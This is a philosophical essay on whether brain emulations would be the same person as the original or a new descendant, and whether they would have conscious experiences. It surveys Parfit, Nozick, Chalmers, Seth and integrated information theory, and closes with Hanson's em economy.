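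An emulation may be too much like the original person to count as a descendant. Having a child means bringing someone else into the world, and some philosophers think an emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied.

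## Whether the emulation is the same person or someone new

An emulation can be the original person's descendant only if it is someone new, since nobody is her own descendant. In that case it is more like her child, and humanity has offspring. If the emulation is the same person, she has gone on living in another form as a surviving member of humanity. Philosophers disagree about which is right, and on several theories the answer depends on how technicians carry out the scan and how many copies they run.

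A perfect copy of a person is not automatically the same person, because two different people could be exactly alike. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

Suppose a laboratory scans Ruth's brain. In the first case, the scan destroys her brain and the laboratory runs one emulation. In the second, the scan is harmless, which is not true of any existing scanner of this kind, and Ruth goes home while an emulation of her starts up. In the third, the scan destroys her brain and the laboratory starts a thousand emulations at once. Philosophers who discuss such cases usually assume that the emulations are accurate and have experiences. Whether they would be accurate and have experiences is a separate question.

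### Parfit and the rule against branching

Most of this debate starts from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the intuitive view, whether a future person is the same person as someone alive today is a further fact, beyond all the facts about body and mind, and the question always has a definite answer. Defenders of this view usually appeal to an indivisible soul. Parfit thought there was no such further fact. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, compares Parfit's view with what most people believe about nations. Once historians know what changed in England in 1066 and what did not, it is partly up to them whether to call it the same nation afterwards.

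Parfit thought the facts that matter for people are mainly psychological. Chains of memory, intention, belief and character connect Ruth at fifty to Ruth at twenty, with later states depending on earlier ones. He called this connection Relation R and held that any cause could sustain it, whether a brain or a computer. A single emulation would then be related to Ruth much as Ruth on Tuesday is related to Ruth on Monday.

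This result fails if there are a thousand emulations. Each has the same claim to be Ruth, so if one of them is Ruth, they all are. But identity works like equality in arithmetic, so if emulation 1 and emulation 2 are both Ruth, then emulation 1 is emulation 2. That is false, because someone could switch one off and leave the other running. Parfit's solution was to count a later person as Ruth if she is psychologically continuous with Ruth and the continuity has not branched. By this standard, a lone emulation is Ruth, but none of the thousand is.

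Ruth's survival then depends on what happens in other machines. If a technician in the next room starts a second emulation, Ruth no longer exists, even though no one has touched the first computer. As long as the laboratory keeps her scan on file, this could happen at any time, even after she has lived for years in one machine.

Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Weir quotes his question, "how can a double success be a failure?" If waking up in one computer is as good as ordinary survival, waking up in a second one as well cannot be as bad as death. Relation R is what Ruth has reason to care about, and it holds between her and each of the thousand. Parfit (1987), in *A response*, said much the same about the Branch-Line Case, in which a person who faces death exists alongside a replica. Because the replica will carry on the person's memories and character, Parfit thought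 this death about as good as ordinary survival.

### Closest continuers and shared pasts

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that a later person is Ruth if she derives from Ruth closely enough, and more closely than any other candidate does. He illustrates this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. If a few members kept meeting in Istanbul, believing the rest were dead, they would be the Vienna Circle in exile, unless a larger group was meeting in America, in which case the Istanbul group would be an offshoot.

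By the same reasoning, if Ruth's only successor is a single emulation, she survives as that emulation, because nothing else continues her more closely. If she survives the scan in her own body, she remains herself and the emulation is an offshoot. If a thousand emulations continue her equally closely, none of them is Ruth, because none is the closest.

When Ruth survives the scan, Nozick's theory works better than a plain rule against branching. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that the plain rule would make a harmless scan fatal. Two people would be continuous with Ruth afterwards, so neither would be Ruth, not even the one who drives home. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians could be scanning him now, and under this rule he might then cease to exist in mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

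A closest-continuer theorist avoids this problem by saying that if Ruth's body survives alongside the emulation, the person with the body is Ruth. But if she can survive as a lone emulation without any bodily continuity, it is not obvious why her body should decide the matter when both exist. Olson calls this kind of exception unprincipled, and Chalmers notes that some people will not accept that their survival depends on things outside them.

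David Lewis avoided the dependence on rivals by counting people differently. He thought of a person as made up of temporal parts and extending through time as a railway line extends through space. Two lines can share a track out of the station and diverge later. Likewise, if the laboratory runs a thousand emulations, a thousand people shared Ruth's first fifty years, and all of them survive. The drawback is that the number of people sitting in Ruth's chair when she was thirty depends on what a laboratory does twenty years later.

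Weir recounts another difficulty that Parfit found in Lewis's theory. If the laboratory runs two emulations and soon destroys one, then one of the two people who shared Ruth's past has died, but someone psychologically continuous with that person lives on. So even on Lewis's theory, wanting to survive is different from wanting relation R to continue. Lewis conceded this.

### Olson's case that people are animals

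Olson thinks puzzles about copies arise from a deeper mistake. He holds that people are organisms, a view called animalism. Someone who looks in a mirror sees an animal of exactly her own size and weight. A material thing can replace all its matter over the years but not all at once, so moving it means moving at least some of its matter. Nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. Whether a scan destroys Ruth's body or leaves it unharmed, the organism stays behind. The computer running her emulation cannot be that organism, because it was never an embryo.

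The same reasoning applies if people are brains. Parfit later proposed that each of us is the part of a human being that does the thinking, and Olson (2015) argued that this proposal contradicts every psychological-continuity theory, including Parfit's own. Even if Olson is wrong, the proposal would not help Ruth if the thinking part is made of tissue, because scanning tissue does not move it.

The usual objection to animalism is that a person could survive as just a living brain. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, imagines surgeons who remove and destroy all of someone's body except her brain, which still works normally. Her mental life would continue, and it is hard to deny that she would too, even though the organism seems to be gone. Some animalists answer that the organism survives for as long as its brain does. Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that a person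 could survive as a living brain, not that she could survive a scan that cuts her brain into slices.

Those who think a scan can move a person often say that a person is a pattern. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, uses the distinction between a type and its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Walker grants that uploading loses the token but argues that it saves the type, and that this may justify the loss. If Ruth were a type, a thousand emulations of her would all be Ruth, just as a thousand printed copies can all be *Moby-Dick*.

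Olson replies that types don't do anything. Ruth falls asleep and wakes up, but a pattern of words or brain activity never changes, even though different things may have it at different times. So she is at most an instance of a pattern, and a laboratory that copies her makes more instances.

He also imagines two societies that hold the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back. The British society wants only a replica that can answer questions about his work, because it fears that the questioning would distress the man himself. Both would have to do the same thing, so a believer in uploading cannot say why the Austrians would get the original and the British a copy. This puzzle does not arise for causal descent, because both computers would hold a descendant of Wittgenstein.

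Olson challenges the view that relation R is all that matters with a thought experiment. Kidnappers will scan him harmlessly, then let him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the emulation. On that view he should be indifferent, but he is not, and he suspects that a completely selfish version of himself would care only about the man with his body. Many people would probably choose as he does. Parfit could answer that the reaction comes from a lingering belief in the further fact, and Olson admits that he may be wrong about where his interests lie.

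### The verdicts, and why branching is harmless to descent

The table gives each theory's verdict on the emulations. "Descendant" means a causal descendant.

| Theory | Scan destroys the brain, one emulation | Ruth survives the scan | Scan destroys the brain, a thousand emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit: continuity without branching | Same person | Descendant | Descendants |
| Nozick: closest continuer | Same person | Descendant | Descendants |
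| Lewis: temporal parts | Same person | Same person as one of two who shared Ruth's past | Each the same person as one of a thousand who shared it |
| Olson: animalism | Descendant | Descendant | Descendants |
| Indivisible soul | Nobody could tell | Presumably a descendant | At most one is the same person |

Under every theory, the emulations have their features because Ruth had hers, so the table doesn't classify any of them as an "unrelated being". Only a brain that matched Ruth's by chance, like the randomly generated one, would be classified that way. Someone who thinks that only genetic descent counts would replace "descendant" with "unrelated being" throughout the table.

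The disagreement in the first column is far from settled. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. Among those with a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with only 12% of those with a biological theory.

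Branching, in which one person is copied into two or more emulations, causes trouble for identity because one thing cannot be two things. But two emulations can both descend from the same person, just as two women can both be Ruth's daughters, equally and without being the same woman. Making a second emulation also would not change where the first one came from, so an emulation's descent does not depend on whether others exist.

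Some defenders of uploading already describe emulations as descendants. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, propose that a mind can split into "multiple descendants of equal primacy". On their theory of identity, no branch has a better claim than another to the original's past. But calling the emulations descendants does not settle whether the person scanned survives, since dead people can have descendants too.

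### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive a destructive scan and one that they would. The pessimistic argument begins with a harmless scan of a man called Dave, which leaves two conscious beings, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

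A closest-continuer theorist can answer that removing the rival makes the difference. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the harmless scan as a case of fission. On this view, Dave is strictly identical to neither being but survives as both, in the sense of Parfit's relation R. This leaves the awkward question of whether DigiDave has an equal claim to Dave's house.

In the optimistic argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months. Any single step seems unlikely to kill him. If replacing a tiny part could do that, the everyday death of brain cells might be killing people without their noticing. So Dave seems to survive all 100 steps. Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours to seconds, and sees no obvious point at which speed becomes fatal.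 At the limit, surgeons replace the entire brain at once, which is close to a destructive scan.

Weir objects that surviving one step does not guarantee surviving them all. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits would work where Lego would not, but Weir says the argument cannot rely on this difference without assuming what it is supposed to prove, that a brain that works the same way belongs to the same person. Chalmers also predicts that friends and relatives would come to accept a gradual upload as the same person. According to Weir, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider replied in 2012 that a replica would convince friends just as easily.

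Chalmers accepts that the two arguments cannot both be sound. He leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan, and he considers gradual uploading the safest method.

### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement has no such advantage over scan-and-copy. To make the comparison fair, they assume that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then connect slow replacement to scan-and-copy through an imaginary procedure in which a master switch replaces every neuron at the same instant.

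Wiley and Koene argue that instantaneous replacement does not differ from scan-and-copy merely because the new brain appears where the old one was. An artificial neuron cannot occupy exactly the same space as the cell it replaces, so its centre would be roughly 10 to 100 microns away. Across 86 billion neurons, even 10 microns each adds up to 860 kilometres. They ask why a few metres across an operating theatre should then matter. If distance did matter, either the patient would die beyond some exact distance or she would partly survive at intermediate ones, and they find both ideas absurd when the resulting brains are identical.

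Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. Even "slow" replacement would be fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing about a million. If Ruth survives the 100-day procedure but not the instantaneous one, there must be either a speed at which replacement becomes fatal or a range of speeds at which she partly survives. They see no evidence for either. They conclude that anyone who accepts gradual replacement should also accept scan-and-copy, and they accept both.

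Weber has the best reply, which is that the speed of replacement does seem to matter for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's faulty parts over the years, the owner still has the same car, but if it scraps every part overnight and builds the same model from new parts, she has a different car.

Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier states cause its later ones. During gradual replacement, established parts keep the object in existence while new parts become established. He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If someone replaces one part per unit of time, 97% of the parts are established at any moment once the process is under way. The share falls to 85% at five parts per unit and 70% at ten. If someone replaces everything at once, no established parts remain to keep the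 object in existence.

His figures follow a rule. If a new part takes time *t* to become established and the whole replacement takes time *T*, the established share is 1 − *t*/*T* when *T* is longer than *t*. The speed of replacement therefore matters only relative to *t*, and nobody knows *t* for an artificial neuron. If it were an hour, a one-day procedure would keep about 96% of the brain established. If it were a week, the same procedure would end with nothing established, though a 100-day procedure would keep 93% established.

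Weber concedes that he must accept either a sharp cut-off or cases in which there is no fact about whether someone survived. He replies that anyone who thinks trees and cars survive gradual but not sudden replacement already has to accept this, though he admits it is harder to believe about oneself. His reply defeats the charge that preferring gradual replacement is irrational, but it does not show that people persist the way cars do. If Parfit is right that relation R is what matters, keeping the same hardware is unimportant.

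Weber, like Olson, holds that the person in a scan-and-copy emulation is always someone new. The methods researchers are developing all involve scanning a preserved brain, and nobody can replace a brain neuron by neuron, so on this view any emulation they might make would be offspring rather than a survivor.

### How far a person can drift

Even if the emulation is Ruth when it wakes, it may not stay closely tied to the woman who was scanned. Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering something Ruth did at fifty or carrying out a plan she made then. It comes in degrees, and Parfit counted it as strong if the number of direct links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness,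 of any length.

Wiley and Koene mention an example the philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. An old general remembers what he did as a young officer, and as an officer he remembered his boyhood, but he has since forgotten it. He is continuous with the boy even though no direct memory connects them.

Suppose that an emulation loses 2% of its remaining direct links to Ruth at fifty in each year it experiences. The rate is invented, and real forgetting is less even. The emulation loses less than 0.01% of the links from one day to the next, so it easily passes Parfit's daily test and the continuity never breaks. But the share left after *n* years is 0.98^*n*, which is 82% after ten years and 49% after 35.

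A biological Ruth who lived to 85 would lose just as much, so copying is not to blame. The difference is the pace. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would live through those 35 years in about 13 days. In one calendar year it would live for a thousand, and fewer than two in every billion of the original links would remain. (An emulation with frozen connections might lose none.)

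Parfit thought that concern for a future person could reasonably weaken along with the psychological connections. Ruth would then have good reason to care how the emulation fares in its first few days and very little reason to care how it fares a year later. By then, "descendant" would describe the emulation better than "survivor", even for someone who believed that it was Ruth when it woke up. In his 1971 paper "Personal Identity", Parfit similarly used "ancestral self" and "descendant self" for selves joined by continuity, and kept "past self" and "future self" for those with direct connections. Causal descent might also outlast the connections, as it could for the edited violinist.

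### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's work to argue that transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and death with technology, make contradictory assumptions about uploading. They want to be uploaded so that they will live on, perhaps for centuries and in great happiness. This assumes that one's own survival matters a great deal, which, if Parfit is right, makes sense only if there is a further fact about who survives. But they think uploading would work because they believe a person is just a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which assumes there is no such fact.

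No direct reply to Weir seems to have been published yet, but he considers several that transhumanists could borrow from earlier writers. Ernest Sosa compared the situation to that of someone who loves cubes and then learns that a cube just is a solid with six square faces. She should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is unbranched continuity should value unbranched continuity. Weir prefers a comparison with someone who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she can reasonably stop caring about it.

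The right comparison depends on why someone wants to survive. A person who liked amethyst for its colour has no reason to change her mind. If Ruth wants to live longer mainly to finish a book and stay close to her friends, psychological continuity might give her most of what she wanted. If she wants the emulation to be her, in a sense that no facts about memory or character could settle, Weir is right that continuity is a poor substitute.

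Mark Johnston proposed a compromise in which identity ordinarily matters, but in bizarre cases such as branching, it is reasonable to extend self-concern to people who are not oneself. Weir answers that this is little use to transhumanists, because they are planning for the bizarre cases.

Transhumanists could instead keep the belief that identity depends on a further fact, such as a soul, and argue that it follows the scan into the computer. But nobody can check whether a soul has done so. Weir observes that religious believers can trust God to bring them safely to the next world, while transhumanists can rely only on engineers. The cautious policy would be to change the brain as little as possible, which rules out most of what transhumanists hope for.

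The remaining option is to give up on personal survival and value the continuing memories and character for their own sake. Weir doubts that this would appeal to many people. The thought of leaving digital replicas to posterity unsettles him, and he would prefer to live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. His dilemma does not apply to someone with the opposite preference. A person who made an emulation because she wanted a descendant would not need it to be her, just as parents do not need their children to be them.

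## Whether an emulation would have experiences

Someone who wanted an emulation as a descendant, whether or not it was her, would probably still want it to have experiences. Suppose Ruth's emulation talks, jokes and worries as she did but has no experiences. It would still be her causal descendant, but many people would deny that it continued anyone's life or had value as a successor. Hanson and the economist Bryan Caplan have debated this question. Chalmers writes that if an unconscious upload were all that remained of him, he would arguably not exist.

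A system has experiences if there is something it is like to be that system. No instrument can detect this, and even a complete physical description of a mouse would not obviously tell us what being a mouse is like. Theories therefore disagree about emulations. Functionalists think experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another (its causal organisation), not on its material, so they expect an accurate enough emulation to have experiences on an ordinary computer. Biological naturalists think only living things have experiences. According to integrated information theory, whether an emulation has experiences depends on the computer's physical circuits, and an ordinary computer has the wrong kind.

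### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument for the functionalist answer in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's state depends on the earlier states of the other components and on inputs from outside.

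Chalmers begins by supposing that the principle is false. Then a silicon duplicate of him could behave exactly as he does and experience nothing. Surgeons could turn him into this duplicate gradually, as in the case of Dave, but by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip. Each chip receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces and responds in the same way, so his behaviour never changes. His experience is complete at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade over many.

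If experience vanished suddenly as chips gradually replaced a brain's neurons, replacing a single neuron could wipe out someone's whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers points out that the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps.

If experience faded as silicon replaced a person's neurons, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have faded experiences. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he sees only a pale pink and feels only the mildest twinge. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and cannot find out. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the remaining possibility, that experience persists throughout and the silicon duplicate is conscious.

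Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Some blind patients sincerely insist that they can see, but something has damaged the way they form beliefs. Joe's abilities have not faded, and nothing has damaged the way he forms beliefs.

This shows at most that the duplicate experiences something. It might still see blue where Chalmers sees red, so he adds a second argument. If surgeons replaced his brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change his experience by enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue. The surgeons could install a silicon version of that tenth in his head as a backup, with a switch between it and the original. As they flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would turn from red to blue and back in his experience, and he would notice nothing even while staring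 at it. Chalmers thinks this is even less plausible than Joe's case. He claims only that the two arguments make the principle likely.

### Which step the opponents reject

John Searle, the philosopher best known for doubting that computers can think, accepted that a patient's experience might fade as chips replaced his neurons, but thought the patient would notice. In a 1992 passage that Chalmers quotes, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and Searle did not believe that the chips could think it. This is a good reply unless thoughts can change while everything in the brain goes on working as before.

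Ned Block accepts the step that Searle resists. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, replacing the material would change the experience, perhaps without the person noticing, just as people can miss a change in a scene in front of them. The comparison only partly supports Block, because Joe could never notice his change, while people who miss a change in a scene can usually see it once someone points it out.

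In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen questions whether there would be anyone like Joe. He assumes that the neural activity behind conscious experience has a holistic structure. If that activity works only as a whole, replacing half of it need not leave half of the experience. Mogensen regards the need for this assumption as the greatest weakness of his response.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao object to the first replacement because they doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth shares their doubt. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a substitute would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds that some neurons apparently fire to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their metabolism, and a chip has no such metabolism. If the replacements behave even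 slightly differently, the whole brain will too, and then there is no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

Chalmers anticipated this, writing that if silicon cannot duplicate a neuron's function, then silicon duplicates do not exist, and a principle about duplicates is unaffected. He is right about the principle, but it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their supporting cells to have the required organisation, so anyone hoping to make an emulation needs more than the principle.

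The objection also applies differently to emulation than to surgery. An emulation would simulate nitric oxide along with the cells it affects, so no chip would have to detect a real gas. Modellers would instead have to track the simulated gas's concentration at a great many points, which would take a lot of computing power and still give only approximate results.

Nobody knows how close the approximation must be. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, express this question mathematically. Suppose one could measure how far two systems differ in organisation and how far they differ in experience, and that the second difference is at most *L* times the first. If an emulation's organisation differs from the original's by less than *ε*, its experience differs by less than *L* × *ε*. If *L* is small, even a rough copy would have experiences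 much like the original's, but if *L* is very large, leaving out a few kinds of molecule could change those experiences greatly. *L* is unknown because neither difference can yet be measured.

### Searle and Seth on living brains

Searle's objection to machine consciousness would apply even to a perfect emulation. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, though he does not. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his version of biological naturalism, conscious states are higher-level features of neurobiological processes, much as digestion is something a stomach does. On this view, an emulation would copy only the pattern of those processes.

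Chalmers applies the gradual replacement argument to Searle's Chinese room. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk who follows that neuron's rules. The clerks then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one clerk does all the work. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organisation survives, the experience does too, though it would not be the clerk's. Many people find this absurd. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, although that seems equally absurd.

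Seth uses "biological naturalism" slightly differently, to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. On this theory, our perceptions are the brain's best guesses about what causes those signals. Some of the guesses are about conditions inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and serve mainly to keep these within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods arise from this kind of prediction, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

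He then argues that even single cells work to stay alive, continually rebuilding themselves out of their own materials. Neither a computer nor the program it runs does this. If experience arises from this self-maintenance, Ruth's emulation would have no experiences, however exactly it modelled her cells and their metabolism.

Seth also points out that an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, so the computation would be the same whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two of them. Living tissue cannot stop like that, and experience seems to flow. This is awkward for people who expect emulations to run at any convenient speed, but it does not rule out experience in an emulation, which could not notice a pause between steps because it would be computing nothing at the time.

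Seth's evidence is mostly indirect. Everything that people widely agree is conscious is also alive, and his theory would explain some features of emotion. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay from January 2026, he admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the 2025 article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth does not claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he allows that a machine could be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense. On his view, artificial descendants could have experiences, but Ruth's emulation on an ordinary computer would not.

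### Whether experience is more like rain or arithmetic

Searle's comparison with digestion has become a general argument. Its proponents say that nothing gets wet inside a computer that models a rainstorm, so there is no reason to expect a computer that models a brain to feel anything. They usually call any computer model a simulation, however closely it follows the brain's internal steps, so they mean the argument to cover emulations.

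Chalmers and Seth agree that a computer model of something is only sometimes the real thing. Chalmers accepts that a modelled storm is dry, but observes that a modelled computer really is a computer, because computing consists entirely in organisation. Seth accepts that a model can be the real thing if what it models is itself a computation. They disagree about whether experience is more like a storm or more like computing, and the storm example cannot settle that question.

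In his 2026 essay, Seth adds that people who hope to upload themselves are close to contradicting themselves, because they want extremely detailed models, which suggests that more than computation matters in a brain, yet expect computation to be enough. A functionalist can answer that the detail might be needed because the relevant computation is detailed. Similarly, an accurate account of a chess game must include every move, even though it doesn't matter what the pieces are made of.

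Kanai and Ma offer a fuller functionalist reply. They concede that neither describing a brain nor matching its behaviour is enough for experience. A file containing a connectome does nothing, and a film of a working brain would not respond differently if someone interfered with it. They also reject a giant table that lists the right response to every input, unless its internal workings match the brain's. A system qualifies only if its own physical states affect one another as the brain's do, including when someone disturbs them. If experience depends on that organisation, any system organised in the same way will have the same experience.

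Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. Their reply shifts the burden of proof to opponents, who must name what the emulation lacks. But they leave open whether an ordinary digital computer running a brain model would qualify, a question to which integrated information theory implies a definite answer.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT). It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's power to affect itself exceeds the power its parts would have separately. According to the theory, a system whose Φ is zero is a collection of parts and has no experience as a whole. What a conscious system experiences depends on the detailed pattern of causes and effects within it.

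Because of this, two systems can do the same things and differ in experience. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes an example from work by Findlay and colleagues, in which a computer of 117 logic gates imitates a system of four. The four gates form a single integrated whole with Φ above zero. The computer reproduces their behaviour perfectly, but as a whole it has a Φ of zero. Some groups of gates inside it have small causal structures of their own, but these are unrelated to the system it imitates.

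In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch apply the same reasoning to a computer that models a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, partly because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. Their caution is warranted, because a four-gate example cannot show that every large computer would break up this way.

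Integrated information theory (IIT) allows for consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. A supporter of IIT might therefore accept Chalmers's thought experiment in which surgeons replace every neuron with a chip, provided that the chips were physically connected as the neurons had been. The theory poses a problem for emulations on ordinary computers, where a limited number of processors take turns updating billions of model neurons from records in memory. Someone who accepted IIT and wanted a conscious emulation would have reason to use brain-like hardware instead.

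Kanai and Ma dispute the way IIT analyses a computer. They ask why the units must be its logic gates, when combinations of hardware states might capture its organisation better. IIT also holds that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the one at which it is most integrated. Without that rule, a computer might, at a coarser level, have the experience of the brain it emulates, whatever its gates were doing. Kanai and Ma claim that the conclusion about emulations depends on this rule, but they do not claim to have refuted it.

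### Why asking the emulation would not help

Asking Ruth's emulation whether it has experiences would not settle the question. Ruth would have said yes, and a faithful copy of her brain would produce the same answer by the same steps, whether or not it felt anything. Functionalists and supporters of IIT disagree about nearly everything else here, but both predict this answer from a faithful copy, as does anyone who follows Searle.

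Chalmers writes that carrying out his experiment with the switch would be pointless because he already knows he would report that nothing had changed, though he thinks such a report would still be hard to dispute. But if every side predicts that report, it can't be evidence for one side over another. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem" in a post summarised on downes.ca. The people the argument is meant to persuade, he argues, have no reason to trust the half-silicon person's testimony. He and David Udell had earlier made a similar criticism of Susan Schneider's "Chip Test", in which a person swaps parts of her brain for chips and checks for missing experiences.

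The emulation's answer is some evidence of how good the copy is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that functionalism is true and, independently, a 50% chance that the engineers copied Ruth faithfully. If the emulation has experiences only when both are true, the chance that it has them is 25%. Suppose also that a faithful copy would certainly claim to be conscious and a botched one would do so half the time. When the observer hears the claim, the chance of a faithful copy rises to two-thirds and the chance of experience to one-third. Further tests could raise the chance of experience closer to 50% but never above it, because nothing the emulation says is evidence about whether functionalism is true.

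If long and careful comparison showed that Ruth's emulation behaved exactly as she would in every situation anyone could devise, the objection that silicon cannot do what neurons do would become hard to maintain. Searle's objection and the one based on IIT would be unaffected.

We normally trust people's reports of their experiences partly because their brains are like ours, made of the same materials and produced in the same way. The emulation shares only the organisation of a brain, and whether that is enough for experience is disputed. It also inherited its habits of speech from Ruth, who learned to say "I see red" when she saw red. Its report is therefore decent evidence that Ruth had experiences, but not necessarily that the emulation does.

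Critics of IIT argue that if changing a mechanism could remove consciousness without altering any outward response, that mechanism cannot be necessary to explain the experimental data. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), which defends IIT, answers that the dispute will be settled by how well each theory explains consciousness in humans, not by more sophisticated machines. That seems right about emulations too. Researchers can compare the same person awake and under deep anaesthesia, knowing that experience is present in the first case and probably absent in the second, whereas no emulation offers such a comparison.

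### What descent would be left

If functionalism is true and the copy is good enough, Ruth's emulation has everything that causal descent could pass on, including experiences. These are like Ruth's because her experiences shaped the brain that was scanned. The emulation is then as psychologically continuous with her as the scan allows, but whether it is Ruth is a separate question.

If Searle or Seth is right and the emulation has no experiences, its causal descent from Ruth is just as strong, because causal descent doesn't depend on experience. Psychological continuity is harder to judge. The emulation would store the facts of Ruth's childhood, act on her plans and show her patience with strangers, and it might keep her promises to her friends. Someone who defines memory and intention by what they do would say that both had survived. But remembering a summer by the sea usually involves reliving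 some of it, and the emulation could not relive anything or miss Ruth's friends.

Tononi and Koch suspect that, under IIT, the computer would count as many tiny systems rather than one. If so, its circuits might have faint experiences, but these would have nothing to do with Ruth. They would depend on how a manufacturer had designed the chips, even though the emulation's conversation would come from her.

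A line of descent could pass through an unconscious emulation and later become conscious again, much as a genome stored on file could rejoin a line of genetic descent. On IIT, engineers could restore consciousness by moving the emulation onto hardware with a brain-like causal structure, while on Seth's view they would need something that was in some sense alive. If the emulation had first run for 35 years on an ordinary computer, the person who became conscious would remember 35 years that nobody had experienced.

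## Who would leave descendants in Hanson's em economy

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson assumes that engineers can make emulations, or ems, cheaply and that ems act much like their originals, then works out what kind of economy would follow. He mostly sets aside whether ems have experiences. He expects their number to grow quickly towards trillions, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. If he is right, almost no one alive when ems arrived would have em descendants.

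### Why cheap copying would push wages down

A human worker takes decades to produce, and each one has to learn a job separately, whereas an em could learn the job once and then be copied. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of an em that trains as a lawyer and then becomes a billion good lawyers.

As long as a copy could earn more than it cost to run, somebody would profit by making another. Employers would give the first copies the most valuable work and later copies less valuable work. In *Robin Hanson*, a Future Thinkers interview, Hanson points out that trillions of workers would have to share a stock of roads, buildings and machines that had not grown in proportion, so each extra worker would add little. Wages would fall to subsistence level for an em, barely covering running costs such as hardware, energy and cooling, and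 would be far too low to feed and house a human.

Hanson thinks subsistence wages have been normal for most of history, because populations grew whenever wealth did. In the last few hundred years, wealth has grown faster than population, because people have found much better ways to make goods but no faster way to reproduce. Copying ems would remove that limit. Governments could set a minimum wage, but Hanson expects employers to evade it by using hidden copies, and strict countries to lose ground to lenient ones. Even if global regulation somehow held em wages at ten times their market level, he says, the result would look much more like his scenario than like the present.

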